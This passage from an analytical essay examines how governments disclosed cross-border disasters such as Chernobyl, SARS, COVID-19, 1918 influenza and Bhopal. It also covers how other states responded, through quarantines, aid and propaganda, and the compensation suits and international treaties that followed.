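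China bore some of K this time, in dismissed officials and lost trust. SARS also led to a reform of the International Health Regulations that lets WHO pass on reports of an outbreak before the government concerned confirms them, which raises p. Ge (2022) found that states that might have been reluctant to disclose outbreaks now disclose them more often.

### COVID-19, December 2019 to January 2020

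China disclosed COVID-19 far faster than it had disclosed SARS. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the early response at the request of WHO's member states, set out the dates in 2021. On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked. By the next day, ProMED-mail had received them, Taiwan's disease control agency had written to WHO, and Wuhan had published a bulletin about 27 cases. WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January, and on 3 January China confirmed the outbreak and reported 44 cases.

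The Chinese authorities took much longer to admit that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan police reprimanded doctors who had warned colleagues online. National officials restricted laboratories from publishing their results, but a team in Shanghai released the virus's genome on 11 January without permission. Thailand found the first case outside China on 13 January. Four days later, epidemiologists at Imperial College London calculated from three cases abroad that Wuhan, which had been reporting 41 cases, probably had about 1,700. China confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting each other and closed off Wuhan on the 23rd.

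Concealment cannot explain all three weeks of delay. Early evidence about a new disease is ambiguous, and a government that raises a false alarm faces sanctions for nothing. But the doctors in Wuhan had seen enough to be worried, and the Panel judged that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January. Local and national officials blamed each other. Wuhan's mayor said on television on 27 January that a local government could release information only with authorisation. As at Chernobyl, the authorities quickly admitted what had already leaked but held back what only they could know, until cases abroad let outsiders check.

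### Censorship in 1918 and the gas at Bhopal

The influenza pandemic of 1918 had no acknowledged state of origin, and the armies fighting the First World War had good reason not to acknowledge one. News of sick soldiers would have revealed weak points in the line to the enemy and discouraged people at home. Britain, France and Germany censored their newspapers, and a United States law of May 1918 allowed long prison terms for criticism that might harm the war effort. In September the editors of Philadelphia's newspapers declined to print doctors' warnings against a parade to sell war bonds. About 200,000 people attended, and the city's hospitals were full within days.

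The 1918 influenza pandemic became known as the Spanish flu because Spain's uncensored newspapers reported it that May, when it struck Madrid and King Alfonso XIII caught it. Foreign papers that could not describe the disease in their own armies could describe it in Spain. The calculation about whether to disclose a disaster assumes that reporting it harms the state of origin, but in 1918 the blame went to the first country that reported openly, and the governments that censored the news were not penalized.

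No foreign country needed a warning about the Bhopal disaster, but local doctors lacked information they needed to treat the victims. According to Broughton's history of the disaster, hospitals did not know exactly which gas was involved or how it affected the body. The plant's medical officer reportedly told them it was an irritant like tear gas and suggested wet cloths over the eyes. Doctors then argued for months over whether the gas had also caused cyanide poisoning. Many survivors never received a possible antidote, sodium thiosulphate, partly because the company and the state authorities disputed the diagnosis. Union Carbide had a financial reason to play down the danger, since it might owe more if the gas was more poisonous, but its silence may also have come from ignorance.

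### Whether heavy harm at home brought disclosure

A large number of victims makes a disaster harder to hide, because hospitals fill up, towns empty and witnesses talk, but only if the witnesses can reach somebody outside. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area. The fallout stayed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit the accident until 1989. American intelligence heard about it within a few years but also kept quiet, so the discovery brought no penalty. The Soviet government hid the Chernobyl accident for less than three days, probably mainly because the wind carried that fallout abroad. Other differences complicate the comparison, since the Kyshtym tank belonged to a plutonium plant for nuclear weapons and Gorbachev was more open than his predecessors.

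Harm at home could also lead a government to disclose a disaster sooner, because it wants help for its own people. Nobody at the Politburo meeting of 28 April gave foreign help as a reason for an announcement, and the Soviet Union had more reactor specialists and soldiers at hand than anyone could have sent. But foreign help may matter a great deal to a poor country with an epidemic.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) covers the meningitis reports that 54 African countries made to WHO between 1966 and 2002. After a large outbreak in 1987 connected with the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, vaccination rules for pilgrims became stricter, which gave countries more reason to hide the disease. Reporting then fell, especially in countries that had reported relatively few cases. From 1996 a new arrangement supplied vaccines for outbreaks, and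 countries that had previously reported nothing began to report.

Some of the fall after 1988 could have been a real decline in disease, but a rule for pilgrims protects only a small part of a population. The rise after 1996 is harder to attribute to a change in disease. Countries probably found it easier to stay silent when they had few cases, and those with many may have had no choice but to report. Once reporting brought vaccines, some countries that could have stayed silent reported too.

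## How other states reacted in the first weeks

Governments that learned of a disaster abroad usually responded with some mixture of protecting their own people, reassuring them, offering help to the state of origin, and trying to take advantage of its trouble. A government often did several of these at once through different ministries. Protection is the best documented, because port closures and food bans leave records and sometimes have a measurable effect on deaths. The evidence on help and exploitation between rivals consists mostly of statements and press reports.

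### Ships in quarantine in 1918

No country had admitted to being the origin of the 1918 influenza, so a government that wanted to keep it out had to guard against ships from any infected port. Most attempts failed because, according to *Back to the Future*, officials either began too late or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms. Some South Pacific islands did much better, and comparing them is useful because neighbouring governments made different choices.

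McLeod and colleagues called a quarantine strict if officials watched all passengers and crew for at least a day before letting them ashore. American Samoa held people for five days, and the other three places with strict quarantine held them for seven. Under a partial quarantine, officials released anyone who looked well.

| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
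| American Samoa | strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | strict | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | strict | under 10 |
| New Zealand | none | 7.4 |
| Fiji | partial | 52 |
| Tahiti | partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | none | 190–220 |

The two Samoas responded very differently to the 1918 influenza. In Western Samoa, which New Zealand had occupied since 1914, officials let passengers land from an infected ship that arrived from Auckland in November 1918. The governor of American Samoa began a quarantine on 23 November. He also offered medical help to Western Samoa, which the New Zealand administrator did not accept. The people of the two territories were closely related, so inherited resistance is unlikely to explain their different outcomes.

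Quarantine explains only some of the differences in the table. New Zealand had no quarantine, but its death rate was a seventh of Fiji's, probably because its people were richer and had more earlier exposure to influenza. Australia and New Zealand make a fairer comparison because they had similar incomes, and Australia's death rate was about a third of New Zealand's.

According to *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures*, from October 1918 Australia held any ship that had had an influenza case on board, and held ships from New Zealand and South Africa for seven days even if nobody was ill. Officials took everyone's temperature daily and sent anyone above 37.2°C to hospital. The main danger came from ships bringing soldiers home from Europe, according to *Public Health in a Federation*, but those voyages were so long that an outbreak had often ended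 before the ship reached port.

The influenza virus got past Australia's quarantine in December 1918 or early January 1919 (accounts differ), about three months after it had reached New Zealand. Australia also held ships leaving its ports for New Caledonia, which had no pandemic influenza until July 1921. Few other measures in these cases protected both the territory that adopted them and another one.

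### Iodine and food in 1986

Although Poland was a Soviet ally, its government did not wait for advice from Moscow before it began giving people potassium iodide on 29 April, three days after the Chernobyl explosion. The drug fills the thyroid with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs little radioactive iodine. In some areas 75% of children had a dose within 24 hours, and 95% of Polish children eventually got one, according to *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*. The same review says 23% of the whole population received it, but that figure probably refers to adults. *Radiation exposure and thyroid cancer* reports more than 18 million recipients, about half of all Poles.

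A dose of iodine taken several hours before exposure blocks more than 98% of the uptake, but one taken six hours afterwards blocks only 50%. The cloud reached Poland before the pills did, and taking iodine within a day of the government's decision is estimated to have cut the radiation dose to the thyroid by nearly 40%. *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors* argues that the pills would have achieved almost nothing if the reactor had been in Poland. That seems too pessimistic, because much of the thyroid dose came from milk over the following weeks, but distance did give Poland time that the people of Pripyat did not have.

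Radiation doses in Poland turned out to be fairly low, so the pills may have prevented few cancers. They did little harm, though. Doctors reported no cases of overactive thyroid and only a few people with other symptoms. When the size of a danger is unknown, a low-risk precaution like this is sensible even if it later proves unnecessary.

Western Europe relied more on food controls. On 12 May the European Community suspended imports of fresh food from the Soviet Union and six other eastern European countries, which it chose by their distance from Chernobyl rather than by measuring the food. It left out East Germany, whose trade with West Germany counted as domestic. At the end of May the Community replaced the ban with caesium limits of 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food and 600 for other food. The ban was a reasonable first step while nobody had good measurements, but much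 of its cost fell on countries such as Hungary and Poland, which lost sales because of a reactor they had no part in running.

### Travel bans in 2020

When WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, it recommended no border restrictions, citing limited evidence that they worked. *Effectiveness of international border control measures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Grépin, Aston and Burns, 2023) reports that every country had nonetheless adopted some restriction by early 2020.

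A simple calculation shows how much time a travel ban can buy. The number of infected arrivals is the number of travellers multiplied by the share of them who are infected. If that share doubles every T days at the origin, cutting travel by a fraction c postpones any given number of infected arrivals by

delay = T × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions on the spread*, estimated that the early epidemic doubled every 4.2 days.

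| Cut in travel | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 3 days |
| 77% | 9 days |
| 90% | 14 days |
| 99% | 28 days |

Each further cut in travel delays the disease longer, but only a complete cut keeps it out. The formula also assumes that all infected travellers come from one place, which soon stopped being true. Chinazzi and colleagues simulated the epidemic in more than 3,200 areas around the world, linked by flight and commuting data. They estimated that about 86% of the cases that reached other countries before China closed off Wuhan on 23 January came from that city. The closure cut exported cases by 77% at first, but the virus was already in other Chinese cities, so exports began to grow again after two or three weeks, mainly from Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen. Within China, the closure delayed the epidemic by only three to five days.

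The simulation also compared travel bans with measures to reduce transmission inside China. If nothing had slowed transmission there, other countries would have detected 170 imported cases a day by 1 March with a 40% cut in travel, and 35 a day with a 90% cut. If transmission had fallen by 25%, they would have detected 26 a day with the smaller travel cut and 5 with the larger one. A modest reduction in transmission at the origin, combined with a weak travel ban, would therefore have protected other countries better than a very strict ban alone. This gave foreign governments a selfish reason to help China control its outbreak.

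Other studies also estimated short delays. *Assessing the Impact of Reduced Travel on Exportation Dynamics* estimates that the fall in travel from China prevented about 226 exported cases between 28 January and 7 February and delayed a major epidemic in Japan by about two days. A model cited in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* gives a delay of 11 days for Africa and 9 for South America, which had fewer travellers from China. According to Grépin and colleagues, one model found that other countries' bans on Chinese travellers prevented only a few hundred more cases by the end of February, partly because the closure of Wuhan had already prevented most of them.

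Most studies of whether border closures slowed COVID-19 are simulations. Of the 135 studies in the reviews that Grépin and colleagues examined, only 43 used observed data, and the two largest comparisons of countries disagree. *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* found that closures aimed at particular countries by 5 February did not slow the pandemic, while total closures in place by 19 March slowed it temporarily. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* examined more than 1,000 closures, allowed for domestic lockdowns and found no evidence that closing borders helped. Many governments closed their borders and locked down at about the same time, so the effects of the two measures are hard to separate. Some closures may have increased transmission at first by prompting emigrants to hurry home.

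Quarantine of all arrivals worked better than bans on particular countries. New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong kept Covid-19 rare for a year or more by combining long quarantines with strong measures at home. Britain's later ban on travellers from southern Africa largely failed to keep out Omicron, because the variant had already arrived and more cases were coming from the United States.

WHO's advice against travel bans was therefore partly right. Bans on travellers from China gave most countries a few extra days or weeks to prepare, and few governments used the time well. But WHO was too dismissive of border measures, since strict quarantine worked for islands in 1918 and 2020. WHO also had a reason to discourage bans even if they worked, because governments that fear bans are slower to report outbreaks.

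### French statements about the Chernobyl cloud

France got most of its electricity from nuclear power in 1986, so its government had more reason than most to keep the public calm. Its public statements came mainly from the health ministry's radiation protection service, the SCPRI, and its director, Pierre Pellerin.

Many French people remember officials claiming that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border. *Le nuage de Tchernobyl se serait arrêté aux frontières* (Schmitt, 2006), a defence of Pellerin that reproduces the original statements, shows that he never said so. On 1 May the SCPRI announced that radioactivity across the country was rising to the level already measured in the south-east. Schmitt concedes that the wording was obscure, but the newspapers understood it and reported it the next day.

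The false claim came from the agriculture ministry, which stated on 6 May that France had been "totally spared" by the fallout because of its distance. The ministry's next sentence mentioned increases in radioactivity. *Tchernobyl une catastrophe* (Belbéoch and Belbéoch, 1993) quotes the first sentence as proof that the authorities wanted to play down the accident. Schmitt calls the statement stupid and incoherent but blames only the ministry. His evidence clears Pellerin of making the famous claim, but not of all other wrongdoing.

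In a statement to doctors and the public on 2 May, Pellerin wrote that the rise in radioactivity would have to be 10,000 or 100,000 times larger before it caused significant health problems. He greatly exaggerated the margin. One later estimate put the average French dose in the first year at about 0.05 millisieverts. The people the Soviet authorities evacuated received an average of about 30 millisieverts, which is 600 times as much.

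In the same statement, Pellerin said iodine pills were unjustified even in the Soviet Union, except within about 50 km of the reactor. Poland was distributing them that week. His advice was badly wrong, because fallout was heavy in villages 200 km from Chernobyl, and thousands of Soviet children later developed thyroid cancer. It probably had no effect outside France. To reassure the French, he had also played down the danger to people much closer to the reactor.

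Later inquiries criticised the SCPRI's measurements and its candour. Aurengo (2006), in *Rapport sur les conséquences de l’accident de Tchernobyl en France*, written for French ministers, found that its 1986 maps rested on only 80 samples, too few to map fallout that varied so much with the rain, especially in Corsica and the south-east. In early May the SCPRI reported deposits below 1,000 becquerels of caesium per square metre. By June its regional averages ranged from 1,000 to 5,400, and later estimates for a few towns exceeded 30,000. A report for the criminal investigation that began in 2001 concluded that the SCPRI had published inaccurate maps and withheld information, but did not accuse it of endangering anyone.

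The courts found no proof of harm. A Paris appeal court dismissed the case against Pellerin in 2011, after prosecutors argued that the accident had no measurable effect on health in France, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le nuage s'évapore en un non-lieu*. Denis Fauconnier, a Corsican doctor who had been among the first to raise the alarm, insisted he had irrefutable evidence of illness there. But Science (2006) reported that thyroid cancer had been increasing in France since at least 1975 and that the increase did not accelerate after 1986, which makes a large effect unlikely.

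Pellerin was therefore probably right that the French were in little danger, but his reassurance failed because the exaggerations and the ministry's blunder convinced much of the public that the state had lied about everything.

### Help for Moscow and Beijing

The United States offered the Soviet Union technical and medical help within days of the Chernobyl announcement. Moscow declined the official offer, but it asked Swedish and West German specialists how to put out burning graphite, and it let in Robert Gale, a bone marrow specialist from Los Angeles. Armand Hammer, an American oil executive with long-standing Soviet connections, arranged the visit. Gale and his Soviet colleagues gave 13 of the worst-affected patients bone marrow transplants, and 11 of them died, several from burns that a transplant could not treat. The visit mattered more as a gesture than as medical help, and Gorbachev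 thanked Gale on television on 14 May, in a speech that also attacked the Western press.

China also received help early in 2020, while nearly all the known cases were still there. Japan, South Korea and the European Union sent masks and protective clothing. The US State Department helped fly nearly 18 tons of donated supplies to China and promised up to $100 million for China and other affected countries. President Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for his efforts.

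The generosity ended when other countries needed the supplies themselves. Germany and France restricted exports of masks in early March, when Italy was short of them, and by late April 80 countries and customs territories had limited exports of medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Most of these governments meant to protect their own hospitals, but some of the harm fell on poorer countries that made no masks.

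### Exploitation

Three days after the Chernobyl explosion, the American news agency United Press International cited an unnamed source in Kyiv who said that 2,000 people had died. The Soviet government said that two had died. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, publicly bet ten dollars that the true number was far higher. He was wrong, because only two people had died by then and the deaths from radiation sickness came later. American officials also presented the Soviet silence as evidence that Moscow could not be trusted.

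Gorbachev had some reason to complain about the reports of mass deaths, but his government's secrecy had made them believable, because foreign journalists had almost no way to check rumours. American criticism of that secrecy was also largely fair, even though it served American interests.

In January 2020 the American commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, caused an outcry by saying that the outbreak in China could help bring jobs back to North America. In March, Chinese officials suggested without evidence that an American soldier had brought the virus to Wuhan, and Trump began to call it the "China virus". According to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), the American military ran a covert propaganda campaign against Chinese medical aid, including vaccines, from spring 2020 to mid-2021.

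The campaign began in the Philippines, where China was offering masks, test kits and eventually its Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 fake accounts, many posing as Filipinos, that told people Chinese supplies were fake or dangerous. In Central Asia and the Middle East, similar accounts told Muslims that the vaccine contained pork gelatin. At least six senior American diplomats objected to the campaign. Facebook staff warned the Pentagon about the accounts in summer 2020, and the Biden White House ordered the military to stop the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021.

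The officers who ran the campaign wanted to counter China's growing influence. One of them said the United States had been bad at sharing its own vaccines: "So what was left to us was to throw shade on China's." The people at risk were in the Philippines, which was neither the state of origin nor its rival.

Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or refused a vaccine because of them. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million Filipinos were fully vaccinated. Sinovac had been available for three months, and a scandal over a dengue vaccine had already made many people wary, so the campaign was at most one of several causes of the low rate. It could still have caused deaths, since Sinovac was the country's main vaccine for about a year.

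### Whether rivals behaved better when the harm stayed local

Rivals might be most likely to exploit a disaster when it hurts only the state of origin, because they have nothing to lose. Four episodes bear on this, counting COVID-19 twice because it first hurt mainly China and later other countries.

| Episode | Where the harm was | Help from rivals | Exploitation by rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
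| Kyshtym, 1957 | Soviet Union | none | none |
| Chernobyl, spring 1986 | mostly Soviet Union | offers of aid, visiting doctors | inflated death tolls, criticism of secrecy |
| COVID-19, January–February 2020 | mostly China | supplies, money | remarks about jobs |
| COVID-19, from March 2020 | worldwide | little | mutual blame, covert propaganda |

The table suggests the opposite. Rivals helped most when the harm was mainly in the state of origin and behaved worst once it had spread. A plausible reason is that a government with few deaths at home can be generous, while one that is losing thousands of citizens needs the supplies itself and wants somebody to blame.

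Other explanations fit these reactions just as well. The United States and China had signed a trade agreement in January 2020, which gave Trump a reason to be polite, and by spring he was campaigning for re-election during an epidemic. China's offers of vaccines gave the Pentagon a motive that had little to do with American deaths. In 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to negotiate over nuclear weapons. The Soviet government had admitted nothing about Kyshtym, so nobody could openly offer help, and the CIA may have kept quiet because publicity would also have hurt the American nuclear industry.

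Four episodes are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose five factors could matter, such as where the harm fell or how well the leaders got on, and each has an even chance of being present in any episode. A factor with no influence would still match the rivals' behaviour perfectly, in one direction or the other, with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one in eight. If all five were irrelevant, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is 1 − (7/8)⁵, about 49%. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests, because two of the episodes belong to the same pandemic and what counts as exploitation is a matter of judgment.

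Four cases can still show that a rule has exceptions. States sometimes offer a rival help with a local disaster, as the United States did for the Soviet Union in 1986 and for China in February 2020, when it sent supplies. Sharing the harm does not reliably bring rivals together. The American military set out to discredit the Chinese vaccine while the United States and China were both losing people to COVID-19.

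## Compensation claims and the international rules that followed

Governments rarely made the state of origin pay for a disaster. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to foreign governments for Chernobyl, although five years earlier it had paid Canada C$3 million for a satellite that crashed there and hurt nobody. New international rules were more common than compensation. Governments agreed on some within a few months, but one prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic is still unfinished after nearly seven years.

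### Why no government sued over Chernobyl

West Germany, Sweden and Britain considered claims against the Soviet Union or kept the option open, but none submitted one. They compensated their own farmers instead.

*Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*, published in the Los Angeles Times in May 1986, reported that lawyers already thought compensation was unlikely. They knew of three useful precedents. The International Court of Justice had held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters, Canada had paid for damage in Washington state from the fumes of a Canadian smelter, and the Soviet Union had paid for its satellite. But Albania and Canada had both accepted the authority of the tribunal that judged them, and a treaty covered the satellite. The Soviet Union had not agreed to let the International Court of Justice hear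 cases against it, so even a government with a perfect claim would have had no court to bring it to.

No nuclear treaty covered these claims. The Soviet Union had not joined the 1963 Vienna Convention on liability for nuclear damage, and neither had most of the countries that the Chernobyl fallout reached. Even if they had all been members, the convention would only have let victims sue the plant's operator in Soviet courts, and it would have let the Soviet Union limit the operator's liability to as little as $5 million.

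Causation was also hard to prove. The cancers that the fallout may have caused abroad were too few to detect, so the provable losses were mostly unsold milk, vegetables and lamb. Those losses resulted from foreign governments' food controls, which Soviet officials argued were excessive. European countries had set different limits for the same foods, which made it hard to show that any one limit was necessary.

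A claim over the late Soviet warning would probably have been stronger than one over the fallout. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, held that international law already required governments to warn others promptly of such accidents, according to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch archive on nuclear energy. The Albanian case supported his view. But a government would have had to show what losses the two-day delay caused, and those losses were small in northern Europe, where the cows were still indoors.

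Governments with reactors also had a reason to avoid setting a precedent. If Britain had won damages for contaminated sheep, Ireland could have used the same argument about radioactive discharges from Britain's Sellafield plant into the Irish Sea. Several possible claimants had themselves spread fallout around the world by testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. This motive is hard to document, because governments have no reason to announce it, but it would explain why no government even sent Moscow a bill to negotiate over.

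### The satellite that fell on Canada

Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris across a huge, thinly populated area. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up.

Both countries had joined the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which makes a state liable for any damage on the ground from an object it launches, even if no one was careless. Canada therefore did not need to prove a mistake, and the satellite's ownership was not in doubt. The two countries disagreed about whether the cost of searching for debris counted as damage when nobody was hurt and no property was destroyed.

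According to *After the Fall*, a study in the McGill Law Journal, Canada claimed only the costs beyond what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and left out interest. The claim came to about C$6 million. Canada submitted it in early 1979, and negotiations began almost a year later. The settlement of April 1981 was for C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the full cost. UNOOSA's *Bilateral and Multilateral Agreements Governing Space Activities* reproduces the text, in which the Soviet Union pays "in full and final settlement" of the matter but doesn't admit liability.

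Canada waited more than three years to receive half of what it had claimed, even though a treaty settled most of the legal questions, Canada was a friendly claimant and the sum was small. A Chernobyl claim would have had none of these advantages.

### Bhopal in American and Indian courts

The victims at Bhopal could seek compensation from a wealthy company, Union Carbide, but it was based in the United States. In March 1985 India passed a law that gave its government the sole right to represent the victims, and the government then sued in New York. American courts award much larger damages than Indian ones, and India argued that its own courts were too slow and inexperienced for a case of this size.

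Judge John Keenan dismissed the case in May 1986 under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, which lets a court decline a case when another country's courts are clearly better placed to hear it. The victims, the witnesses and most of the records were in India, and he found that Indians had run the plant. India's government had argued that its own courts were not good enough to hear the case, while Union Carbide had praised them. Keenan required Union Carbide to accept the authority of the Indian courts, and an appeal court upheld the dismissal in January 1987.

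India then sued in Bhopal, eventually for about $3.3 billion. The parties spent two years arguing over interim payments before India's Supreme Court approved a settlement of $470 million in February 1989. Split equally among the 558,125 people whom the state government later counted as injured, the settlement would have come to about $840 each, with nothing left for the families of the dead. In 1991 the court upheld the sum but revived the criminal charges that the settlement had ended, and said India's government should make up any shortfall.

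In 2010 a Bhopal court convicted seven Indian managers of negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman at the time of the leak, never stood trial, and the United States refused to extradite him.

India's government also asked the Supreme Court in 2010 to reopen the settlement and award about 78 billion rupees more, roughly $950 million at 2023 exchange rates. It argued that the original counts of deaths and injuries had been far too low. Five judges rejected the request in March 2023. They held that only fraud could undo the settlement, and they criticised the government for raising the matter two decades late and for never buying the insurance it had promised for the victims.

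The 1989 settlement was probably too small, but the government had agreed to it, and a company has little reason to offer a settlement if it can never be sure the settlement is final. The victims lost either way, and the law that gave them a powerful representative had also taken away their right to refuse the deal.

### American states against China

Plaintiffs have filed almost 30 suits against China over COVID-19 in American courts, but no government has sued it in an international one. The main obstacle to the American suits was that American law normally gives foreign states immunity. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China*, some members of Congress proposed an exception for COVID-19, but none of the bills passed.

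Missouri sued China, several ministries, the Communist Party, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and others in April 2020. The courts dismissed most of its claims, which were about letting the virus spread. The claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment survived because an appeal court decided in 2024 that the alleged hoarding was commercial activity, which sovereign immunity does not cover. The successful claim therefore concerned reaction harm, and the direct harm done by the virus never came to trial.

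The defendants did not appear in *Missouri v PRC* (2025), and the district court entered a default judgment of about $24.5 billion. It accepted an estimate by Missouri's expert that the hoarding would cost the state $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added $123 million for overpriced equipment, and tripled the total as antitrust law allows.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* calls the damages fanciful, which seems fair. The court did not discuss how to separate the effect of the mask shortage from other causes of Missouri's losses, such as the state's decision to issue a stay-at-home order later than almost any other state. It also treated the nine defendants as one, though one of them, a research institute in Wuhan, had nothing to do with export controls. An American lawyer quoted there asks whether the United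 States should likewise answer to Chinese courts for keeping vaccines for its own people in 2021.

Mississippi won an even larger default judgment, over $25 billion, in November 2025. About $4 billion was for actual losses. Most of the rest came from a penalty of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million masks, gloves and gowns that the state said China had hoarded. The judge applied a different law to deaths, with a penalty of $500 each.

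Missouri will struggle to collect on its judgment. It announced that it would pursue "Chinese-owned assets, including farmland", but a court can seize only the defendants' own property, and a foreign state's property is immune unless the state used it for the activity behind the claim. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) points out, Missouri would have to show that China had used the farmland to hoard masks. The rules are somewhat looser for the Wuhan institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but Missouri served them by email, which was probably invalid, and left them out when it began trying to collect.

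Three of the defendants, the Wuhan city government, the academy and the institute, sued Missouri in Wuhan in April 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit*. They want apologies in American newspapers and, as Fortune (2025) reported, the equivalent of $50.5 billion, about twice Missouri's award. The court held a hearing on 30 October 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Corona-Klage in Wuhan*. Chinese defendants are also asking the American court to cancel its judgment, and Missouri argues that the request is too late. Legal experts told the Salina Post (2025) that the Chinese suit further reduces Missouri's already remote chance of payment and could expose American assets abroad to retaliation.

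None of this has compensated anyone. The suits have let officials in each country blame the other in front of their own public, and an American state and a Chinese city now each have a legal claim that the other is unlikely to pay.

### Why bystanders paid for the Chernobyl shelter

After the Chernobyl accident, money went in the opposite direction, from countries that had received the fallout to the country where the reactor stood. Soviet workers had built a concrete and steel shelter over the ruined reactor in about seven months. By the 1990s it was leaking and at risk of collapsing, which would have thrown radioactive dust into the air. Newly independent Ukraine could not afford to replace it.

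In 1997 the G7 countries and Ukraine agreed on a plan to repair the shelter over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set up a fund to pay for it. More than 40 governments, the European Commission and the bank contributed. The work cost about €2.1 billion, including about €1.5 billion for a steel arch that engineers slid over the old shelter in November 2016. The arch was meant to last a century, but a drone pierced it in February 2025. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

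Self-interest partly explains why the donors contributed to the arch. Split equally, the €2.1 billion would have come to about €50 million per donor, which a government should be willing to pay to avoid a one in twenty chance of losing €1 billion. Britain and Norway, which were still restricting the sale of some sheep at the time, could easily imagine losses on that scale. But the arch would protect Norway whether or not Norway contributed, so self-interest alone would have tempted every donor to let others pay. G7 pressure and public pledging conferences helped overcome that temptation.

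The donors also benefited in other ways. Ukraine promised to close the last working reactors at Chernobyl and did so in December 2000. Western companies won the construction contracts. The nuclear industry had its own reason to help, because another accident could have turned more voters against reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* says the accident led to major changes in safety culture and East-West cooperation.

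Nobody had to admit liability for any of this. Contributions to the fund were gifts, so they set no precedent for claims about other countries' reactors. By 1997 the government that had run the plant no longer existed, and it would have been hard to demand money from Ukraine, which was spending a large part of its budget on the accident.

### What the 1986 conventions require

The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident at a civil or military reactor, or at certain other nuclear facilities, releases radioactive material that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The state of origin must then "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the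 IAEA, of the time, place and nature of the accident. It must also supply whatever information it has on the cause, the size of the release, the weather and the measures taken to protect people.

The convention sets no numerical threshold for "safety significance" and no deadline in hours, so the state of origin judges whether and how soon it has to report. It doesn't require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily. It has no provisions for compensation or penalties. It also doesn't require a state to report an accident whose fallout stays within its borders, so it would not have covered the Kyshtym explosion of 1957.

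A cloud of ruthenium-106 exposed these gaps in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across much of Europe detected it. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals and suspected Mayak, the plant where the Kyshtym tank had exploded. Russia denied that anything had happened there and sent no notification. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia may not have broken the convention. The convention might not have made Moscow report the 1986 accident much sooner, because officials there spent most of the first day believing that the reactor was intact.

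The companion treaty, the Convention on Assistance, is weaker. A state in trouble may ask any other member for help, and the state it asks must promptly say whether it can provide any, but is not obliged to do so. No state has to ask for help, so Moscow could still have declined the American offer under this treaty. The convention does settle practical matters that could delay a rescue, such as who directs foreign teams, who pays them, and whether anyone can sue them for mistakes.

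### Health rules after SARS and COVID-19

Before SARS, the International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members asked for a revision in 1995, but the work went slowly. They adopted the new regulations in May 2005, two and a half years after the first SARS cases.

The 2005 version covers any event that might become an international emergency, including a chemical or radiation accident. A government has 48 hours to assess a reported event, using four questions:

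- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. The last question turns a government's fear of sanctions, its main motive for silence, into a reason it must report.

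WHO may also use reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. In January 2020 China took two days. The regulations set no penalty for a late reply, don't allow WHO to send investigators without the government's consent, and don't require countries to share virus samples. Governments that impose travel or trade barriers beyond WHO's advice have to explain why, but most governments imposed such barriers in 2020 anyway.

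After COVID-19, governments amended these regulations in June 2024 and negotiated a separate treaty. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", along with a mechanism to help poorer countries find money and a committee to encourage compliance. They added no sanctions. The United States had helped start the process with proposals in 2022, but the Trump administration rejected the result. The US withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, as reported in Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a hostile account of the negotiations.

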